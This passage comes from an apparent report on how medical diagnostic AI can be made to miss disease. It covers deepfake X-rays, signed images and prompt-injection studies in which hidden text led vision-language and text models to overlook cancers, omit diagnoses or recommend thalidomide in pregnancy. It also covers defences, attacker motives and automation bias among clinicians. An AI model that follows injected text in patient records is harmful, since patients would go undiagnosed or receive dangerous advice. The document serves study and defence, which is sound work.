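More recent work has focused on fully synthetic X-rays. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that neither radiologists nor language models that accept images can easily tell them from real ones. The figures in Particle.news' *Deepfake X-Rays Can Fool Radiologists and AI, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* come from 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them generated by ChatGPT or a specialised model called RoentGen. Once the radiologists knew some were fake, their accuracy averaged about 75%, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. The AI models scored between 57% and 85% on the ChatGPT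 images and between 52% and 89% on RoentGen's chest X-rays, compared with about 50% for guessing.

These results don't apply directly to a scan from which one tumour has been removed. A synthetic X-ray inserted into a patient's file may conflict with earlier scans, because the anatomy visible in medical images is often as distinctive as a fingerprint. An edited scan keeps the patient's own ribs, heart and blood vessels, so it is probably harder to recognise. If the removed tumour was new, comparing the edited scan with an earlier one may not reveal the change.

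### Signed images and access control

Hospitals can check whether a file has changed since the scanner produced it without relying on someone to spot the change. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging devices immediately store a hash, a short code computed from the whole file. Changing a single pixel changes the code, so anyone can later detect a faint perturbation, an erased tumour or added text by recomputing the code and comparing it with the stored one.

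Comparing an image's hash with a stored one is useless if an attacker can replace the stored hash along with the image. A digital signature solves this. The device combines the hash with a secret key to produce a signature that other people can check but only the device can create. Unlike training on perturbed images, signing doesn't reduce diagnostic accuracy or depend on guessing what kind of alteration an attacker will make.

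Signing images is difficult in practice because hospitals routinely compress, resize and convert them, and each of these legitimate changes breaks the match between an image and its signature. Hospitals would need to keep the signed original and record every later step. Many older scanners presumably can't sign images, so a hospital has to choose between turning away unsigned images from other clinics and accepting them without protection. Record systems also have no shared method of authentication, as Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2019. They cite the change of diagnosis codes described earlier as an example of how slowly hospital software changes. It took up to 15 years and cost major centres as much as $20 million each. Signing images might be easier, but it would need the same kind of coordination between manufacturers and hospitals.

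A valid signature shows that a file is the one the device created. It doesn't show that the device scanned the right patient, and it can't reveal anything added to the scene before the picture was taken, such as a visible patch.

Access control complements signing by limiting who can alter images and records and logging what they do. It takes staff time, and an overly strict system could delay urgent care. It also offers little protection against staff whose jobs require editing the files. Neither Finlayson and colleagues nor the later experiments on altered scans measured how many attacks these precautions would stop in a working hospital.

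### Text that a model follows as an instruction

Language models are vulnerable in a different way because they receive their instructions and the patient's documents as one stream of text, with no formal way to tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means adding text that the model follows as if it came from the user. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct injection, which arrives in the user's own message, from indirect injection, which arrives through another source, such as a document the model retrieves. Indirect injection matters more for missed diagnoses because the doctor asking the question may never see the added text.

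In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether injected text could make models overlook cancer. They used CT and MRI scans, endoscopy pictures, tissue slides and other images from 18 patients with confirmed, visually obvious cancers. They made 594 attacks on four models, placing the text in the written request, the image or the preceding image.

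| Model | Cancers missed without injected text | Cancers missed with injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The first column is already alarming because these cancers were supposed to be easy to see. Even without an attacker, none of the four models was fit to look for cancer on its own.

In some images the text was so faint or small that people were unlikely to notice it. This made little difference to GPT-4o and Reka Core, but the Claude models missed far fewer cancers when the text was faint, perhaps only because they had trouble reading it. Clusmann and colleagues also tested two defenses. They asked a second copy of each model to look for malicious content and correct the first answer, and they tried instructing the models to behave ethically. Only the ethical instruction helped,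 and only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 64.8% to 27.8%.

Injected text can also make a model leave a disease out of a summary. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 hospital discharge letters and 19 medical images, using Gemma-3-27B, a model whose weights are public. In one case, the model's normal summary named a kidney cancer and the patient's other illnesses, but when the letter contained injected text, the model produced fluent, general reassurance instead. Two physicians reviewed a sample of answers and flagged almost none of those with omissions. A clinician could spot the missing cancer by reading the original letter, but summaries are meant to make that unnecessary.

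The model's internal activity revealed manipulation much more often than its answers did. Hauke and colleagues used a second model to translate that activity into plain language, and a third to judge whether the translation suggested manipulation. This method caught 49 of 50 omissions in the discharge letters with one form of injection and 45 of 50 with another. The same judge caught only two and one, respectively, from the answers alone. The judge raised a false alarm on at most two of 50 unaltered letters. The result also held for another model, Llama-3.3-70B.

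The method is promising, but it worked less well when the injected text promoted a particular drug. With one form of injection, it caught only seven of 50 such cases in Gemma, and in Llama it flagged no more altered cases than unaltered ones. To use the method, a hospital also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies that offer their models only over the internet generally don't give customers.

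### Whether newer models do better

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between model generations. The study tested four models on 100 short video clips. Injected text in the written request reduced the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 74% to 26%, and that of its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 45%. Without an attack, both versions found every case of bleeding in the ten clips where it was visible. When false text was shown throughout the video, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 43% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 23%.

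The newer model was better, and it sometimes warned that the text didn't match the video. But it still missed nearly a quarter of visible bleeds because of a caption, so it isn't safe to rely on in an operating theatre. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help. It raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL on the altered bleeding clips from 42% to 67%, but lowered that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 50% to 37%.

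Studies of medical advice also give little reason to think that newer models are immune. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports that three small commercial models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 simulated conversations with injected text, compared with four of 108 without it. The researchers then tried a refined attack on three leading models, using one scenario in which the unsafe advice was to take thalidomide during pregnancy. It worked in all five attempts on each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five attempts per model are too few to give a precise rate, and recommending a dangerous drug is a different error from missing a disease. Still, thalidomide's harm to unborn children is so well known that the models should have refused to recommend it.

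Injected text can mislead a model without giving it an instruction. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added a false medical claim to questions from a pool of 10,932. Average accuracy across 11 versions of current models fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models abandoned about half of their originally correct answers, and this share rose to 69.5% when the claim appeared to come from an authority such as a guideline.

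A model's medical knowledge was a poor guide to how well it resisted false statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, had the highest original accuracy at 83.5%, but gave up 65.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower, at 81.3%, and gave up 36.1%. When the researchers included a true statement supporting the right answer along with false ones supporting each of the others, the models gave up only 18.7% of their correct answers on average. A single false statement with nothing to contradict it seems more dangerous.

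The harm from a successful attack depends on what the model then recommends. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tested 13 models, mostly older ones, on 9,697 items, 1,226 of which contained an attack. Another model rated the harm in each answer. Attacks hidden in retrieved documents caused a higher proportion of moderate harm, and a lower proportion of severe harm, than attacks in the user's message. Reducing the number of harmful answers didn't always reduce the number of severely harmful ones, so a defence that blocks most attacks may still let through the most harmful ones.

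### Keeping the record apart from instructions

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, found that having several AI agents discuss each case, so that one might object to a suspicious passage, is not a reliable safeguard. They added one misleading passage to each of 591 exam questions about patients, using eight kinds of attack. With Qwen3.8-27B, the attack changed 28.7% of a single model's correct answers to the attacker's choice, compared with 26.8% and 21.7% for two kinds of agent team. With the older Llama-3.3-70B, it changed 52.2% of the single model's correct answers and 60.9% of the team's. All the agents read the same altered record, so they tended to make the same mistake.

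Another approach is to mark where the patient's record begins and ends and treat everything inside only as information. On the MDAgents team, Sakib and colleagues compared these markers with other existing defences and with their own.

| Defence | Successful attacks, Qwen | Successful attacks, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Markers around the record | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| Warning the model about injected text | 18.7% | 61.1% |
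| PromptArmor, which finds and removes injected text | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Checking judgements against findings | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Markers did not help. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in documents, did little better, with 54.7% of attacks succeeding. Its accuracy on unaltered cases was only 61.9%, compared with 81.4% for ordinary Llama. Combining the best existing defence for each kind of attack stopped the passages that contained instructions. The combination was much weaker against a note reporting that specialists agreed on the wrong answer, which still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. Such a note contains no instruction to filter out, and real records contain many similar sentences.

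Sakib and colleagues therefore stopped looking for injected text. Their defence sorts the sentences in a record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If a judgement supports the system's answer, another model checks all the judgements against the findings alone and removes those the findings don't support. The system then answers again. The idea came from observing that models which had followed a false note rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases when asked to check it separately.

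This changed accuracy on ordinary cases by less than half a percentage point and cost about $2 per 1,000 records. It was less effective when the systems wrote free-text recommendations instead of choosing from a list. On the attacks in MPIB, it reduced harmful answers from 26.5% to 14.1% for the Qwen team and from 33.3% to 19.9% for the Llama team. An attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the text still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases.

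The defence can also remove true notes. On the hardest set of questions, the Qwen team's accuracy was 37% without any note, 83% with a correct note, and 52% with both a correct note and the defence. The checking model keeps a judgement only if its own medical knowledge supports it, so most of the losses were on questions it couldn't answer itself. In a hospital, a specialist's correct diagnosis of an unusual disease might be the note it is most likely to delete. The defence could then cause such diseases to be systematically missed, so developers should test it on rare diseases before using it.

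The method also assumes that the findings are true. If someone changes a laboratory value in the record, the check will compare every judgement with the false value and may reject the correct diagnosis. Sakib and colleagues leave this problem to whoever controls the source of the data. A signed laboratory result would let the hospital detect the change, just as a signed scan would let it detect that someone had erased a tumour.

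## Whether anyone would do this, and how sabotage differs from accident

Experiments show that people can deliberately make a diagnostic model miss disease. This is a practical risk only if someone who gains from a missed diagnosis can access the data or the model, or works with someone who can. The change must also work in a real hospital and go unnoticed long enough to do harm.

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) makes the best-known case for taking the risk seriously. It starts with medical billing in the United States, where insurers use software to help check claims, and doctors and hospitals already shape their claims to get them approved. Some commit outright fraud, some "upcode" (bill for a more expensive service than the one they provided), and some merely choose their codes with care. As insurers start asking for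 images and notes as proof, these doctors and hospitals will have a reason to adjust those too.

In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, lead author Finlayson (2019) answered "Nowhere close!" when asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in health care. He put dataset shift first on his list of more pressing problems.

### Who gains from a missed diagnosis

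Billing mostly rewards false diagnoses rather than missed ones. In the *Science* article's imaging example, an insurer pays to remove a mole only if a melanoma model confirms the diagnosis, so a fraudster would want a harmless mole to look malignant. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020* describes a patient who came for a tetanus booster and whose bill recorded back pain she didn't have. Fraudsters also have simpler methods than fooling a model, as Matthew Lungren, a Stanford specialist in medical imaging AI, said in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019): "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system, frankly."

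One billing example does remove a diagnosis from the records. According to Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay. It told them to list the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead. Nobody has to lie, and the patient may benefit. But a model trained on those records would learn that obese patients seldom have the syndrome.

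Whoever has to pay when a doctor finds disease has the clearest motive to want it missed. American coal miners with black lung, a disease caused by coal dust, can claim compensation, often from a former employer, and chest X-rays are central to the claim. Friedman, De and colleagues examined 63,780 X-ray readings by 264 doctors in *Association between Financial Conflicts of Interest and International Labor Office Classifications*. Doctors who worked mostly for employers found no black lung in 92.6% of their readings, compared with 24.8% for doctors who worked mostly for miners and 63.2% for those who worked only for the government.

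These figures don't show that money changed anyone's reading, since employers could have hired doctors who already tended to find little disease. A payer could likewise choose the software product or threshold that finds the fewest cases, without tampering with anything.

A company testing a drug could also have a motive. If a regulator accepted a model's reading of scans as evidence that a drug works, the company could alter the scans taken after treatment so that the model detected less disease. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues presented this as a future possibility. The immediate victims would be people who later took an ineffective drug, not patients with a missed diagnosis.

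Patients sometimes want to hide a condition, and they can manipulate a diagnosis just by staying silent or deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, 28.3% of 1,220 pilots said they didn't want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms, for fear of losing their medical certificate. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimates that unreported health problems played a part in 5% of fatal accidents in US general aviation in 2015. Athletes can cheat on computerised concussion tests, which compare a player's score after a blow to the head with an earlier baseline. If the player deliberately does badly on the baseline, a score lowered by a concussion may later look normal.

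People who simply want to hurt someone have little reason to choose this method. Finlayson told Axios that "there's way more effective ways to kill a person" than manipulating a cancer diagnosis. In his FAQ, he compared the threat to pacemaker hacking, which had been possible for more than a decade, though few people seemed motivated to try it. This argument works well for murder but less well for a payer or a drug company, which may be indifferent to the harm and want only the negative result.

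Secretly making a diagnostic AI miss disease is a poor method of extortion, because a criminal has to reveal the tampering to demand payment. Locking a hospital out of its own computers is a more direct threat. Abtahi and colleagues name foreign governments among the possible culprits in their scenario of a corrupted base model. A government might value an attack that is hard to trace, but cancers missed over several years would give it little immediate leverage.

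### Who can reach the data or the model

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed research on the security of health care AI and described the likely attackers.

| Possible attacker | Possible motive | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Avoiding stigma, or moving up a surgical waiting list | Only the information the patient supplies |
| Clinician or other care staff | Payment for unnecessary treatment, insurance fraud | The model's inputs and answers |
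| Company that hosts the model | Curiosity about private data, rather than sabotage | Training data, sometimes the model itself |
| Insurer or similar organisation | Profits that depend on the model's output | Little without an accomplice |
| Cybercriminal | Ransom, stolen data | Whatever weak hospital systems expose |

Those with a motive to sabotage diagnostic AI rarely have the access to do it. Insurers may have the strongest financial motive but have little access. Abtahi and colleagues note that radiology technicians, records staff and research coordinators can all add to training data as part of their normal work, but few of the motives above apply to a technician. A company that makes or sells diagnostic software is an exception, because it controls the product and profits from it.

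Outsiders may also be able to get in. Many hospitals still run outdated operating systems, and Chang and colleagues say that criminals exploit known weaknesses in the systems that store scans. Bruce (2026), in *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*, reports that an AI model found a serious flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive data, which does not by itself let an intruder change it. Still, if AI makes such flaws easier to find, intruders will have less trouble getting in unless hospitals install fixes quickly.

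Published research is a poor guide to which attacks are likely. Chang and colleagues found that 43.8% of the studies they surveyed concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a finished model. Diagnosis from images was the subject of 41.1% of the studies, while only 2% dealt with predicting disease risk. Finlayson's work shows how such a skew can arise. He wrote that his team first chose images because most high-profile research was about them, then shifted to insurance claims, where the health care industry was doing most of its machine learning.

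### What has happened in practice

No regulator, hospital or manufacturer appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone deliberately made a diagnostic AI miss disease in real patients. In 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues knew of no sophisticated attacks in health care, and the scenarios in Abtahi and colleagues' 2026 review are hypothetical.

This is some evidence that attacks are rare, but not strong evidence, because a missed disease looks like an ordinary error and few people have been collecting reports. Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, reports that ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, only opened its reporting network to AI errors in August.

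Laboratory experiments also don't show whether an attack would work in a hospital, where other software processes the images and a clinician or a later test may contradict the model. Two criminal cases are relevant here, though both involved older technology and neither involved hacking.

The first concerned Practice Fusion, an American company whose medical records software showed advice to doctors as they worked. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and the manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, although the Justice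 Department didn't say how many they would have written anyway. The alert promoted a treatment rather than hiding a disease, but the case shows that a company with motive and access did corrupt software that doctors relied on.

The case of Magellan Diagnostics, which made devices for detecting lead in blood, is closer to a systematic miss. The devices gave falsely low results on blood drawn from a vein. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Plead Guilty to False Statements* says that executives hid the fault from customers and the FDA, leading to inaccurate results for an estimated thousands of children and other patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical devicemaker to pay $42M in malfunctions case* reports that the company knew of the fault before the product's release in 2013. The company told the FDA it had discovered the problem in late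 2014, and warned customers in 2016.

So patients can receive false reassurance for about three years, even from a regulated product that many laboratories use. We can't infer from one case how long such schemes typically last, because a scheme stopped within a week is unlikely to lead to a criminal prosecution.

### Whether to act before the first confirmed case

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues were undecided about how early to intervene. They cited the early internet's "procrastination principle", under which designers left many problems for users to solve as they arose. Acting early might prevent harm, but it could also commit hospitals to defences against the wrong attacks and delay useful tools. Jonathan Zittrain, a co-author, leaned towards waiting. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Bracing Medical AI Systems for Attacks* (2019), he recommended that developers "release and iterate as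 we learn" instead of trying to anticipate every terrible outcome.

That approach works when failures are visible. It is weaker for missed diagnoses, which may take years to surface. By then, the evidence of what went wrong may be gone. The article itself suggests extending existing laboratory rules to cover precautions such as the stored hashes described earlier. This avoids much of the dilemma, since hashes reveal any kind of alteration and also help explain accidents.

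### How an investigator could tell

Sabotage and accident may produce the same misses, in which case, by Bayes' rule, the misses alone don't change the odds of sabotage. Even strong evidence of sabotage can leave accident the more likely explanation if accidents are much more common. Suppose one systematic miss in 1,000 is sabotage, and an investigator finds that a single account changed hundreds of labels with no clinical reason. If that finding is 200 times as likely under sabotage as under accident, the odds of sabotage rise to 200 to 999, a probability of about 17%.

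An investigator should therefore start by finding where the error entered. This requires the exact version of the model and its threshold, the original scans with hashes made at capture, the recorded scores, and the training labels with a history of every change.

| Cause | Does the model still find old cases it once found? | Were the training labels right? | Do recent scans match their originals? |
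|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset shift | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest labelling error | Never found them, or stopped after retraining | No, often across many staff and years | Yes |
| Deliberate relabelling | Never found them, or stopped after retraining | No, perhaps with changes from a few accounts or dates | Yes |
| Altered scans | Yes | Yes | No |

Dataset shift should also start around the time of some change in the hospital, such as a scanner update. Honest and deliberate labelling errors are the hardest to tell apart. A log can show who changed a label and when, but not why, and a careful attacker would spread the changes out.

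The black lung programme had the same difficulty with human readers. The Center for Public Integrity found that one radiologist at Johns Hopkins had read X-rays in more than 1,500 cases and never reported severe black lung, though other doctors saw it in hundreds of them. Chance can't explain this, because 3.6% of readings in Friedman and colleagues' data were positive for severe disease. At that rate, the probability of no positives in 1,500 independent cases is 0.964¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴. According to ABC News (2013), a judge wrote in 2009 that the record contradicted the idea that such errors by the radiologist and two colleagues were "mere oversight".

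But ruling out chance doesn't establish an intention to mislead. The radiologist told ABC News that the readings were his opinion and that he had a right to it. A lawyer quoted in The Hospitalist thought that some doctors who work for coal companies sincerely hold a different, often outdated view of the disease. A model trained on such a doctor's readings would miss the disease in the same miners whether or not he was sincere.

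Comparing readings by who paid for them gives better evidence, because the payer doesn't change what is on the X-ray and so should make no difference to honest errors. Among doctors whom employers had ever hired, Friedman and colleagues found that 77.2% of first readings, which the government commissioned, were negative, compared with 90.2% of later ones. This looks bad, particularly since an employer would mainly want a second opinion on a positive reading. However, the comparison pools many doctors, and those who found the least disease may have done few of the government readings.

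Concussion researchers have tried to build a check for deliberate failure into the test. In *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder as a Mediating Variable for Invalid Baseline Profiles*, Petrossian, Kelly and colleagues (2025) examined 39,140 baseline tests, of which software marked 1.7% as invalid. Cheating is one cause, but people with ADHD also had more than twice the odds of an invalid result, so the flag alone can't identify cheats. *Diagnostic accuracy of tablet-based software for the detection of concussion* describes an extra task, in which people adjust two circles until they look the same size. People with and without concussion do it about equally well, so a very poor result suggests that someone is failing on purpose.

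### Who needs to know

The cause of a missed tumour doesn't change the patient's treatment, but it does affect who else the hospital should call back. A scanner update puts everyone scanned since then at risk, corrupted labels affect one group for as long as the model has been in use, and altered scans might affect only a few people. To identify these patients, the hospital has to know where the error entered, but it doesn't have to prove intent.

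Intent matters more to the manufacturer. After an honest labelling error, it can correct the labels and retrain the model. After sabotage, it also has to remove the attacker's access and distrust everything else from the same source, because the attacker may adapt to the repair. A regulator would want other companies that used the same data or base model to check their products, and might need to involve the police.

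Safety measures shouldn't wait for that investigation. Inaccurate results, whatever their cause, were enough for the FDA to warn the public not to use Magellan's devices on blood from a vein. The later criminal case was about concealing the fault, not creating it. Prosecutors charged the executives with selling misbranded devices and, in one case, making false statements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for Concealing Malfunction in Lead Testing Devices* lists the company's penalties as a $21.8 million fine, $10.9 million in forfeiture and at least $9.3 million in compensation.

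An AI company could do the same without tampering with any labels, scans or code. If its staff discovered that a model missed most cases of a rare cancer and the company kept selling it without telling hospitals, the accidental misses would become deliberate.

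## Whether clinicians catch what the model misses

Hospitals that use diagnostic AI mostly expect a doctor to look at the case too. This protects patients if the doctor actually examines the case and tends to make mistakes on different patients from the model. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient safety organisation ECRI, doubts that hospitals know whether the doctor's check works. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he questions how much a nominal review protects patients, since requiring a clinician to glance at an X-ray doesn't show how often reviewers catch serious errors.

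Even a careful review may not be independent. The probability that both miss a disease is

P(model misses) × P(doctor misses | model missed).

Suppose a doctor and a model each miss 10% of patients with a disease when working alone. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the doctor instead accepts the model's negative result half the time and reads the scan properly the other half, the doctor misses 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%, of the patients the model missed. The doctor then catches 45% of the model's misses instead of 90%, and together they miss 0.1 × 0.55, or 5.5%, of patients with the disease.

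The doctor and the model can also miss the same cases when neither influences the other. Suppose the disease is faint in a tenth of the patients who have it, and the doctor and the model each miss 55% of the faint cases and 5% of the rest. Each misses 10% of cases overall, and both miss 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or about 3.3%. If the doctor also accepts half of the model's negatives unread, 6.6% of cases are missed by both.

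### Experiments with wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated answer when one's own judgement would have been better. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into categories by how suspicious they looked, with suggestions that the radiologists were told came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Any wrong category counted as an error, so these figures don't show how many cancers the radiologists would have missed.

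Three other experiments examine false "normal" results separately from false alarms. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed 90 chest X-rays to six radiologists on four occasions, with invented AI results on the last three. The researchers labelled four cancers normal and eight healthy X-rays abnormal, and later excluded one radiologist who had partly seen through the deception. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a real product made by Lunit. Ten NHS breast screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the software and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 of its false alarms.

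Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 American clinicians to treat nine cases each, drawn from a set of 45 real cases of respiratory failure. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these, and leaving any condition a patient had untreated counted as a miss.

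| | Misses without AI | Misses after a false "normal" | False alarms without AI | False alarms after an AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | 2.7% | 20.7–33.0% | 51.4% | 80.5–86.0% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 31% | 41% | 40% | 55% |
| Taib and colleagues | 29% | 61% | 79% | 61% |

A false "normal" from the AI increased misses in all three experiments, but the size of the effect is less certain. Bernstein and colleagues' miss rates come from five radiologists reading four X-rays, so the 33.0% has a margin of error from about 22% to 47%. The AI in all three experiments was also wrong far more often than a good product would be, so the results show what happens when the AI is wrong but not how often that occurs. Doctors may be even less suspicious of a product that is nearly always right.

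Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second on the cancers the AI had missed, compared with 0.47 without AI. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane takes this drop as the reason readers missed more cancers, writing in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the visual search itself contracted. But a 6% drop in fixation rate seems too small to explain why sensitivity fell by nearly half. The readers probably looked at most of these cancers and then discounted what they saw, so requiring them to look longer might not help much.

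The AI's false alarms had a less consistent effect. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers raised fewer false alarms of their own when they used the AI, even on healthy women whose mammograms it had marked. The software displayed a score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers more than the mark worried them. On one normal mammogram, where the marks scored between 10% and 35%, the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two.

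A false alarm also gives the doctor something specific to inspect and reject. In a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms reduced the number of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 19 to seven out of 30, but made no difference to very experienced readers' ratings. After a false "normal", the doctor has to find the disease unprompted.

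Taib and colleagues therefore advise manufacturers to set thresholds that reduce misses, since readers may dismiss the extra false alarms. They also advise against adding more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. A lower threshold usually produces more marks, so manufacturers may need a better model to follow both recommendations.

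### What makes doctors less likely to follow a wrong answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Experience reduces the bias, but not reliably. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, wrong predictions reduced treatment accuracy by 10 percentage points among physicians and 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training. But in the mammography experiment, the readers who lost 32 points of sensitivity were experienced specialists.

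Showing clinicians the model's confidence isn't enough either. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians saw a score from 0 to 100 for each disease and still followed the wrong scores. When a prediction was likely to be wrong, a second group saw a message that the model deferred to them instead of a score. Their false alarm rate returned to 41%, about the same as without AI, but their miss rate stayed at 42%. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that the message didn't indicate whether the disease was present. Perhaps they still took it as a sign that the disease was absent, or perhaps the diseases with visible scores came to mind more easily. The miss rate rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 13 among the others, though the groups also differed in age and profession.

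Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the model, look more promising. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment led by Pesapane in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations when they saw the recommendation first, and 17.8% when they also had heatmaps. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the heatmaps appeared in the last of three sessions with the same images. Heatmaps are also likely to be less useful for a tumour that the model didn't respond to at all.

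In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, when the AI wrongly called an X-ray normal, radiologists missed the cancer 33.0% of the time. That fell to 20.7% in the session with boxes drawn around suspicious areas, although the cancers the AI missed had no box. The researchers suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort. But the session with boxes was again always last, so the order of the sessions may explain some of the drop.

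Pesapane recommends that doctors form their own reading before seeing the AI's answer, but his experiment gives this only weak support. Radiologists who read first changed a correct answer to follow wrong advice in 33.9% of cases, compared with 36.1% for those who saw the advice first. That difference is smaller than its standard error, which is about 5 points with 180 readings in each condition. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue before seeing the AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 7% isn't comparable with Pesapane's figures because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

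When doctors read a case before seeing the AI's output, their initial judgment is on record, and a hospital can use it to measure how often the AI changes a correct answer. The record should include the planned treatment as well as the diagnosis. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainees who had put a breast finding in the right category still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases.

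People don't always defer more to a machine than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

### When doctor and model together find more

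A doctor with AI often does better than a doctor alone. In RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They detected cancer more accurately with AI and spent more time looking at the lesions, although their average sensitivity and specificity didn't clearly change. Pesapane cites a July 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists.

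How much AI feedback helps clinicians depends on how often the model is right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, correct feedback improved accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong feedback reduced it by 4.8. On those figures, feedback helps on average if it is right more than 4.8/(13.4 + 4.8), or 26%, of the time. Most products easily exceed that overall, but a model that systematically misses one subtype of a condition may fall below it for that subtype.

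In the earlier example of a disease with a common and a rare form, suppose doctors alone find 70% of the cases of each form. Suppose also that with AI, they find every case it flags but only 40% of those it misses, roughly the rate in Taib and colleagues' experiment.

| | Common form | Rare form | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Found by doctors alone | 665 | 35 | 700 |
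| Found by the model alone | 874 | 5 | 879 |
| Found by doctors using the model | 904 | 23 | 927 |

Doctors working with the model find more patients than either doctors or the model alone, so a trial that counted all cases together would correctly show an overall benefit. But they find 12 fewer of the 50 patients with the rare form than doctors did without AI. The combination helps both groups of patients only if doctors can still recognise the rare form themselves when the model classifies it as normal. The German breast screening study is encouraging because the radiologists caught the triple-negative cancers that the software missed.

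### Scans that wait and scans nobody reads

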